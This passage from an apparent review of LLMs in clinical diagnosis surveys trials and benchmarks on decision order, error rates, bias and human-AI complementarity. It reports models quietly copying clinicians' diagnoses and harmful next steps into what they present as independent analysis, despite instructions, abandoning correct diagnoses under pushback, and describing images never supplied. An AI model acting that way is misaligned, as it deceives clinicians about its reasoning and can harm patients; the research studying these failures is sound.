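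The three-point gap between AI-first and AI-second could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a gap of about ten points, and the data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for AI-second to an eight-point advantage for AI-first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which Everett and colleagues call the actionable decisions, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. In the AI-second group, the actionable score rose after the AI's analysis in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, nearly always by one point out of four.

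The AI was instructed to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the researcher who ran the sessions saw signs in the transcripts that it did not. The team took 29 cases from each group and checked how often the AI's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses. It did in 3% of the AI-first cases, where the AI had not seen any physician's answer, and in 48% of the AI-second cases. For next steps, overlap was complete in 24% of the AI-first cases and 52% of the AI-second cases.

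The sample is small and covers only two of the six vignettes, and another LLM decided which diagnoses matched. But 14 cases against one is a large difference, and the AI-second physicians had no easy way to notice it. Nearly all of them (97%) said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their differential diagnosis, probably in part because they were reading their own diagnoses a second time.

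### Content steering

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They call it content steering, meaning that the AI incorporates a clinician's diagnoses or plans into what it presents as its own analysis. It is related to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, but is harder to spot because the AI does not say that it is agreeing with the clinician.

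The team used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight LLMs, where a variant is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Each variant analyzed each case 20 times under three conditions:

- It received only the case.
- It also received an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and sensible next steps.
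- It also received misleading input. The researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous.

In the last two conditions, the instructions told the model not to mimic the clinician.

With expert input, the share of answers that contained at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. All 21 variants listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Because the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list, a model could improve simply by repeating it, and the experiment can't distinguish repetition from better reasoning.

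Misleading input lowered the share of answers with the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in 14 variants and by far the largest in GPT-4o, at 29.8 points. The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis but contained no argument against it. Real clinicians also leave it out; of 92 physicians' answers from Everett and colleagues' trial, 25 lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it.

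Clinicians rated how much harm each of the 246 bad next steps could do. The table gives the share of these steps that the models included in their own plans, averaged over all variants.

| Worst likely harm | In at least one of 20 runs | In more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models would have included some of these steps without the misleading input. Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting included 39% of the mildly harmful steps in at least one run, yet the misleading input barely raised its overlap with the bad plans. For GPT-4o, the input raised the overlap by 34 points. Everett and colleagues' trial used GPT-4, so the near-copying it found may partly be a weakness of older models. But misleading input also affected some newer models. GPT-5 without extra reasoning listed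 the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when it had only the case, and in 65.1% after misleading input.

Lopez and colleagues found several ways to reduce the damage from misleading input. In one, they added a clinician's admission of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", to the input for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models then listed the correct diagnosis about as often after misleading input as they did alone, and they still benefited from expert input. The statement and two similar prompts also sharply reduced how often the models repeated mildly and moderately harmful steps. The prompts worked less reliably on the most dangerous steps, and one made GPT-5 include more of the potentially fatal ones.

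Another method was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. By the table's figures, this removed most of the harmful steps, including more than four-fifths of the potentially fatal ones. It also discarded 20.5% of an expert's helpful steps, and 20 runs cost far more than one. More reasoning before the answer reduced GPT-5's loss from misleading input, from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but had no consistent effect in the Claude and Gemini models.

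A model that resists bad input may also resist good input. In a further test, the researchers argued with the models about the final diagnosis. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one when they argued for it, but it also switched from the right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but it also accepted only about 27% of valid corrections. So when a model changes its diagnosis during an argument, the clinician learns little about who is right.

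### Which order protects whose independence

When the AI answers first, its answer is independent of the clinician's view, provided that the clinician enters only the case. But the AI can then influence the clinician, who forms a view with its list in front of them. Everett and colleagues suspect that an AI's answer is more persuasive when it comes first. The higher actionable scores in their AI-first group fit this idea, since the AI was usually right about these cases. The same effect would encourage overreliance when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not deliberately include wrong answers to measure that.

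In AI-second work, the clinician answers first, so the AI cannot influence that answer. The clinician's answer can still influence the AI if it is included in the AI's input, as it was in Everett and colleagues' trial, and instructing the AI to ignore it was not enough. A more dependable design would store the clinician's answer separately, run the AI on the case alone and then compare the two answers. Lopez and colleagues warn that the clinician's answer can still steer an AI when it merges the two opinions. A tool can limit this risk by also showing the AI's original answer unchanged.

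If the software doesn't keep the clinician's and the AI's answers separate, clinicians can write down their own view and then ask the AI without revealing it. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list of diagnoses before entering any human reasoning if the model easily changes its answer to match the user's. If the model tends to keep its answer when challenged, they advise treating that answer as a separate opinion rather than debating it.

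A physician and an AI that answer separately can still make the same error if they rely on the same information. A physician who suspects a heart attack may describe the chest pain and the ECG in detail and leave out the unequal blood pressures. Her description then suggests a heart attack even if she never mentions her suspicion. Giving the AI the whole patient record would make it less dependent on her choice of facts, but the notes may contain the suspected diagnosis.

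Even an independent second opinion helps only if the clinician uses it well. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people received advice from an AI while judging whether movie reviews were positive. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's, they followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected more right advice, and their accuracy did not significantly improve. Unlike those participants, physicians can gather new evidence. If one opinion favors a heart attack and the other a torn aorta, a CT scan can settle the question.

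## How often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors could do

Suppose the physician treating the man with the torn aorta asks an LLM what could explain his pain. The answer lists dissection fourth and recommends a blood thinner while she waits for more tests. A researcher would count this answer as correct if the right diagnosis only had to be on the list, or as wrong if it had to come first. Either way, the score would not reflect the advice to give a blood thinner, which could kill him.

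Error rates for medical AI depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Recent LLMs usually include the right diagnosis in their list of possible diagnoses but rank it first less often, and they can give dangerous advice even when the diagnosis is right. An AI can also leave out a vital step, recommend a harmful one or make up a finding, and it can perform worse for some groups of patients or in a new hospital.

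### Tests on real emergency records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1 on the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians each listed up to five diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit, working only from text. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told which came from an AI, and they could rarely tell. The table shows how many lists contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

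| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The AI's lead was largest at triage, when the record contains the least information. By admission it was only two patients ahead of the better physician, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI's list still lacked the correct diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients at triage and for 14 at admission.

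The comparison was somewhat unfair to the physicians. Both were specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine, and they had to judge patients they could not see or examine. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, partly because emergency physicians mostly decide how urgent a case is, whether to admit the patient and what to do immediately, and often the disease is identified only later.

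In another of their experiments, o1-preview, an early version of the model, analyzed 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them but put it first in only 52%. In about a quarter of the cases, a clinician who looked only at the top suggestion would have missed a correct diagnosis lower on the list.

These cases are public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its training data ended and in 73.5% of the later ones. This difference could be due to chance, but the test included too few cases to rule out a modest advantage from memorization.

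For 136 of the cases, physicians also judged the model's plan for which tests to order next. They rated the plan as correct in 87.5% of cases, helpful in 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. However, eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* quotes Brodeur as warning that a model may get the top diagnosis right but also suggest unnecessary tests that could expose a patient to harm.

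Some diseases, such as aortic dissection, are so dangerous that a physician has to consider them even when they are unlikely. Brodeur and colleagues checked 18 of o1-preview's answers to teaching cases for these "cannot-miss" diagnoses. The median answer included 92% of them, but a quarter of the answers included 62% or less. The model did not do significantly better here than the older GPT-4 or the physicians, although it clearly beat both on several other tasks.

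### A simulated patient who reveals only what is asked

MAI-DxO, a research system from Microsoft, has to choose its own questions, whereas a finished record already contains the answers to questions a clinician thought to ask. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the simulation built to test it.

In the simulation, an LLM called the Gatekeeper has the full file of a published case, including the diagnosis. The participant, either a physician or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. The Gatekeeper reveals a finding only if the participant asks for it, and it refuses vague requests such as "blood work". A second LLM, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct,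 meaning that the diagnosis would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

MAI-DxO uses a single LLM to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third, the "challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth suggests cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis.

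The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells one of the cases. The patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and settled on a vague combination of causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

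Microsoft AI presented its latest results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* on October 22, 2026, the day they appeared in *Science*. The table gives the share of final diagnoses that were correct, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
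| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The AI appears almost four times as accurate as physicians working without references, but 2.3 times as accurate as physicians using them. Even the 36% that physicians scored with references probably understates what a hospital would achieve. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the physicians were generalists and did not work with specialists on the difficult cases, as they might in practice.

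MAI-DxO did slightly worse on the typical cases than on the difficult ones, while physicians did better on the typical ones. The difficult cases are published, so the underlying LLM may have seen some of them in training. That could explain the difference, but the two sets of cases differ in too many other ways to tell.

It is also unclear how much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from its five roles. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time and ordered $7,850 worth of tests per case. With MAI-DxO in its cost-conscious setting, o3 was right 79.9% of the time and ordered $2,397 worth. The panel mainly helped this model avoid expensive tests, although a costlier setting reached 85.5% accuracy and weaker models gained more accuracy than o3 did.

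The simulation lacks much of what makes diagnosis hard. Participants don't have to calm a frightened patient or feel his abdomen, because the Gatekeeper reports examination findings in clinical language. Results arrive immediately, and the patient does not get worse while the participant thinks. The simulation includes the price of a biopsy but not the risk of bleeding.

Some of the test results are also made up, because participants often asked for tests that the original doctors had never ordered. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these results were unavailable, but this revealed that the participant was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results that fit the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But results that always fit the case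 are probably easier to interpret than real ones, which include false positives and harmless abnormalities that mislead doctors.

Every patient in the difficult set also has a diagnosis worth publishing, so the score can't measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a minor viral illness. Microsoft plans a study in which real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center interact with the system while physicians assess the same patients independently.

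### How often following the advice could cause severe harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures the safety of advice more directly. Its benchmark, NOHARM, is based on questions about real patients that primary care physicians at Stanford sent to specialists. The team altered details to protect privacy and selected 100 cases from ten specialties. For each case, they listed actions a physician might take, including bad ones, for a total of 4,249 across all cases.

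Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that carrying it out could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 indicate mild harm, and ratings from 4 to 6 are uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the same extreme rating, 9 or 1. An LLM then compares each AI's written advice with the list of actions. The LLM's matches agreed with those made by physicians about as well as physicians' matches agreed with each other.

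The 2026 version of the study covered 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search the medical literature. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. Across all systems, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

Wu and colleagues compared these rates with a plan to do nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Every AI did better, but that is a low standard. In the other 63% of cases, the list contained no action that all three physicians considered vital, so even an empty answer could not contain a severe omission. If omissions made up four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors too, that system left out a vital action in roughly half of the cases that had one.

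An omission is also hard for a clinician to notice. If an LLM recommends the wrong drug for the man with the torn aorta, the physician can catch the error by looking up the drug. But if it recommends sensible tests for a heart attack and never mentions a CT scan, checking each recommendation won't reveal that the scan is missing.

NOHARM probably counts some omissions that would do little harm in practice. The grading LLM often marks an action as missing when the advice only implies it. Many of the missing actions involved counseling or follow-up, which an AI or a generalist may not have treated as part of the question. Asking for complete advice improved the general-purpose LLMs' results, which suggests that some omissions came from a narrow reading of the question rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The same request worsened the clinical tools' results, probably because their makers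 had already given them detailed instructions.

The percentages apply to puzzling outpatient cases in which someone follows the written advice and adds nothing to it. They don't measure how often patients are injured in live use, where a physician might supply the missing step or reject the harmful one.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found that omissions were the larger problem. Average scores for harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six LLMs, while no model averaged more than 0.61 for harm from bad recommendations. A version of Anthropic's Opus graded the answers, and Opus also had the lowest omission score of the tested models, so the ranking may be biased in its favor. Such bias is less likely to explain the gap between the two kinds of harm, because the gap appears in all six models.

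### Wrong recommendations and invented facts

A dangerous recommendation can sound reasonable, as one NOHARM case shows. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She turned blue, her blood pressure and heart rate became unstable, and she developed a rash and violent shivering. She recovered and wanted her next dose in two weeks.

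Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with the dose, with drugs to dampen the reaction, a slower infusion, checks every 15 minutes and a warning to the patient that the next reaction could be worse. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the dose, citing guidance to stop the drug after a reaction this severe. It also recommended an urgent referral to an allergy specialist, and that any attempt to build up her tolerance take place only where intensive care was available.

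Gemini's precautions make its plan look careful, and a physician who doesn't know the guidance might well accept it. The plan also doesn't refer the patient to an allergy specialist. Other harmful recommendations come from the clinician's own plan, when an LLM repeats a bad step in it.

An invented fact can be harder to catch because it looks like evidence. Wu and colleagues cite research by Asadi and colleagues in which models confidently described images that nobody had given them. Suppose the chest X-ray of the man with the torn aorta fails to upload, but the LLM still reports that his mediastinum looks normal. The physician now has a false reason to doubt dissection. She could catch the error by opening the X-ray herself, but she might not bother if the description sounds specific.

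NOHARM is not designed to catch this kind of error because it grades the recommended actions. An AI that invents a finding but still recommends the right test loses no points. NOHARM also doesn't check citations, although clinicians value them and an AI can misquote a paper or make one up.

### Different advice for different patients

A tool can perform well on average but poorly in a small group of patients. If it catches 90% of disease in nine-tenths of patients and 60% in the remaining tenth, its overall sensitivity is 87%, assuming the disease is equally common in both groups. Yet it misses disease four times as often in the smaller group. Researchers can find such a gap only if they report results by group and have enough patients in each. Brodeur and colleagues studied 76 emergency patients, which was too few to detect one.

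Researchers can also test LLMs by changing a patient's description while keeping the medical facts the same. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs this way on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions, one without any social label and 31 that described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or wealthy.

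The labels changed the models' advice. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and basic tests or no tests more often for those with low or middle incomes. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate. They also directed Black and homeless patients toward urgent or invasive care more often than when the same patients had no label.

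A social label can be medically relevant. For example, a homeless patient may have nowhere to recover, which is a good reason to admit him. But income does not affect whether a torn aorta needs a CT scan. If a model recommended only blood tests for a man with chest pain because he was poor, he could miss the scan that would have found the tear.

The nine models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment measured advice rather than outcomes, and the models received the labels in plain words. Removing the labels might not solve the problem, since a patient record contains other clues, such as an address or insurance type.

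### When a tool moves to a new hospital

External validation tests a system on patients from a different place or time than the patients whose data were used to build it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-known example of why this matters. Epic, which makes patient-record software, built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

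Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the score against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The patient developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached the threshold | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
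| Score stayed below it | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The score missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It also added little to what clinicians already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

A new threshold would not have solved the whole problem, although Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. Wong and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63 at Michigan. The mammography system in London, by contrast, could still distinguish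 women with cancer from those without it and mainly needed new thresholds.

In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis prediction model. The company now recommended training the model on each hospital's own patients before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the score less dependent on whether a clinician had ordered antibiotics.

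The last change was needed because a clinician who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order partly reflects the clinician's opinion. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) counted only the original version's scores from before clinicians had begun to respond to a possible infection, and found that the model did about as well as a coin toss. Local training alone can't fix this, because local records also contain antibiotic orders.

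General-purpose LLMs can also do worse when irrelevant details change, even though they were not built from three health systems' records. Each NOHARM case has ten variants with changed details, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history, and physicians confirmed that these changes should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, though the clinical tools' performance fell less than that of the general-purpose LLMs. Notes from another hospital will differ in many more ways, including abbreviations, templates and what staff record. A hospital can test a tool on its own notes by running it on current patients without showing clinicians the output, as Kelly and colleagues did with mammograms in London.

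## Whether a clinician with AI diagnoses better

Clinicians may catch some of an AI's mistakes but also reject some of its good advice, so error rates such as NOHARM's don't show how well clinicians do with an AI's help. To measure that, researchers have to test clinicians and the AI together.

Researchers judge a clinician working with AI by two standards. The easier one is whether the clinician diagnoses better with the AI than without it. The harder one is complementarity, which means that the clinician and the AI together do better than either does alone. A hospital that wants to help its physicians needs a tool that meets the easier standard. Complementarity matters to anyone who wants to know whether a physician's review makes the AI's answers more or less accurate. Most recent trials with LLMs have met the easier standard, but hardly any have shown complementarity.

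### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a clinician and an AI separately diagnose the same 100 patients.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 66 | 9 | 75 |
| Clinician wrong | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a clinician gets 75 right and an AI gets 85. Both are wrong in six cases, so a pair that chooses between the two answers can get at most 94 right. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports a similar ceiling from a real comparison of clinicians and the model o1-preview, in which at least one of them was right in 94.3% of cases (the "union accuracy").

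How close the pair comes to 94 depends on the 28 cases in which only one of them is right. If the clinician keeps 80% of their own right answers in those cases and accepts 50% of the AI's, the pair scores

66 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.5 × 19 = 82.7

This beats the clinician alone but not the AI. A more trusting clinician, who keeps only 50% of the nine answers that only they get right but accepts 90% of the 19 that only the AI gets right, reaches 66 + 4.5 + 17.1 = 87.6 and beats both. The trusting clinician abandons more of their own right answers, but the gain from accepting more of the AI's outweighs that loss.

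In general, let *h* be the number of cases that only the human gets right and *a* the number that only the AI gets right. The clinician keeps a share *k* of the first group and accepts the AI's answer in a share *r* of the second. Then:

- The pair beats the clinician if *a* × *r* > *h* × (1 − *k*).
- The pair beats the AI if *h* × *k* > *a* × (1 − *r*).

In other words, the clinician has to gain more right answers from the AI than they give up, and has to overrule the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The second condition is the harder one in this example. When the two disagree, a clinician who accepts only half of the AI's right answers can't beat the AI, even by keeping all nine of their own right answers, because the pair then scores 84.5. Tossing a coin in every disagreement would score 80 on average.

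### The formal conditions

The example assumes that an answer stands whenever clinician and AI agree on it. Under that assumption, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that the pair is more accurate than either alone (complementarity) exactly when two conditions hold. Human Correction means that when the final decision sides with the clinician against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. Algorithmic Correction means that when the final decision sides with the AI against the clinician, the clinician is wrong more often than right. These are the two inequalities above, written as probabilities. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, Human Correction is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the clinician.

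Real clinicians sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed, or find the right one after both were wrong. Campagner and colleagues cover this too. If the clinician abandons *L* right answers that both had given and corrects *G* errors that both had made, complementarity requires

*hk* − *a*(1 − *r*) > *L* − *G* and *ar* − *h*(1 − *k*) > *L* − *G*

Researchers compared their theory with seven datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the datasets used a simulated AI. Clinicians with AI beat clinicians alone in all seven, but beat the AI alone in only three. The clinicians' initial diagnoses had been more accurate than the AI's in those three datasets and less accurate in the other four.

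The paper attributes the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes clinicians less likely to correct it. But its own counts suggest that clinicians fell short of the AI mainly because they rejected its correct answers. In 1,548 decisions about knee MRI scans, the radiologists kept 202 of the 223 right answers that the AI contradicted (91%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer in only 46 of 284 cases (16%). Radiologists using the AI were right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for the radiologists alone and 80% for the AI alone. In the other three failures, clinicians kept about 85% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, and accepted 34–41% of the AI's right answers when they were wrong.

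### Why two assessors should be better than one

The argument for adding an AI's opinion to a clinician's rests on four premises:

1. The AI is right in some cases that the clinician gets wrong.
2. In those cases, the clinician actually sees the right answer.
3. The clinician accepts enough of these answers to make up for any right answers they abandon.
4. The cases in the trial resemble those in a clinic.

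If the first three premises hold, a clinician with AI diagnoses better than a clinician alone in the trial, and if the fourth holds too, the result extends to practice. Complementarity also requires Human Correction. A trial can support one premise but provide little evidence for the others.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, run in late 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six written cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. Graders scored the same parts of each answer as in Everett and colleagues' trial, from the possible diagnoses to the next steps.

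Later trials used different AI tools, tasks and participants. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 physicians, three-quarters of them nephrologists, diagnosed up to ten difficult kidney cases. The AI group answered alone and then saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 58 physicians trained to use LLMs. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based tool certified in Europe for medical use. In that trial, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway worked on three published rheumatology cases.

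| Trial | What the score measures | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Quality of reasoning (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | Quality of reasoning (average) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis in the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
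| MedPage Today (Prof. Valmed) | Right diagnosis in first place | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The two-point difference in the 2024 trial could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain. GPT-4's score when used alone suggests that it could produce many right answers, although that score comes from only three runs on each of six cases. But the researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own, so we can't tell from the trial whether the physicians never saw the good answers or saw and rejected them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, emphasizes that the explanations Goh and colleagues proposed remain untested. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis of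 physicians' chat logs. Some physicians had pasted in the whole case and others had typed short searches, but no approach was associated with higher scores, which makes poor prompting a less convincing explanation.

The nephrology trial removes most of this doubt because the software showed GPT-5's suggestions to every physician in the AI group. In 178 cases, the suggestion was right and the physician's first answer was wrong, and physicians corrected 85 (48%) of these answers. Of 69 initially correct answers, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Physicians who saw the suggestions still scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 alone.

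Prof. Valmed may have been right too rarely to improve physicians' accuracy. It put the correct diagnosis first a third of the time, about as often as physicians using their usual resources. But the study used only three cases, so the tool's score depends heavily on which diseases the researchers picked. Its clearest benefit was speed, at 94 seconds per case compared with 206. Physicians in the AI group were right only 22% of the time before they consulted the tool, so a study without a control group would have credited it with an 11-point gain, even though the control group did just as well without it.

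### Treatment plans and real patient records

The tests above concern diagnosis, but physicians also have to decide what to do next. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on five written cases with open-ended questions about management. As in the 2024 diagnostic trial, all had conventional resources and some also had GPT-4. According to Barone and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.2, and took about two minutes longer per case. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* that physicians with GPT-4 still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

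*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AMIE, a research system from Google, using the records of 107 real patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient from test results, one with AMIE and one without. The assisted cardiologist could read AMIE's assessment and ask it questions. Subspecialists then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

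| Subspecialists' judgment | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (20.6% ties) | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The assisted cardiologists did better at planning treatment and choosing further tests. The subspecialists had no clear preference between assisted and unassisted diagnoses. The trial is therefore good evidence that AMIE improved the cardiologists' overall assessments, but not that it made them better at diagnosis. It also didn't compare assisted cardiologists with AMIE alone, so it can't show whether the two together do better than AMIE does by itself.

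Only nine cardiologists took part, all from Stanford, and they knew when they were using AMIE. The subspecialists came from the clinic where the team had developed AMIE's prompts, although different specialists had helped with that work. Preferences are also an indirect measure, because a specialist may prefer a more thorough assessment even if it doesn't change what happens to the patient. The subspecialists also criticized some assisted assessments for excessive detail.

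### Pooled results

Feuerriegel's meta-analysis, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pools 15 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025, with 498 physicians in total. Physicians with an LLM were slightly more accurate than those without one, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.20. Hedges' *g* puts results from different studies on a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with an LLM would do better than about 58% of physicians without one.

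Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover generative AI in all fields, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people working alone, with a *g* of 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a *g* of −0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual results may be wrong. But the overall pattern matches the same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which was done by conventional means and covered mostly older kinds of AI.

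The 2024 analysis also split the results by whether the human or the AI was stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the pair beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the human was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. The seven clinical data sets showed the same pattern, and the 100-case example shows why. A stronger AI helps the clinician more because it gives more right answers. But it also makes fewer errors for the clinician to catch, and each right answer the clinician rejects lowers the pair's accuracy.

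### Why the results differ

Results vary partly because control groups had different resources. The control physicians in the 2024 diagnostic trial could use resources such as UpToDate and Google and scored 74%, which left limited room for improvement. The nephrology trial gave its control group no such resources. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, also barred reference works. Their 42 physicians diagnosed 40 rare diseases alone, read an LLM's suggestions and diagnosed the same cases again that day. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones, while the LLM alone reached 90%. The study had no control group, so we don't know how much a textbook or a second look would have helped.

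Training may matter too. The trial with LLM-trained physicians had by far the largest gain over conventional resources, an adjusted 27.5 points. But that trial did not test the effect of training, and its control group scored low, which left much more room for improvement than in the 2024 trial. In the 2024 trial, physicians who used LLMs more than once a month gained about five points and the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

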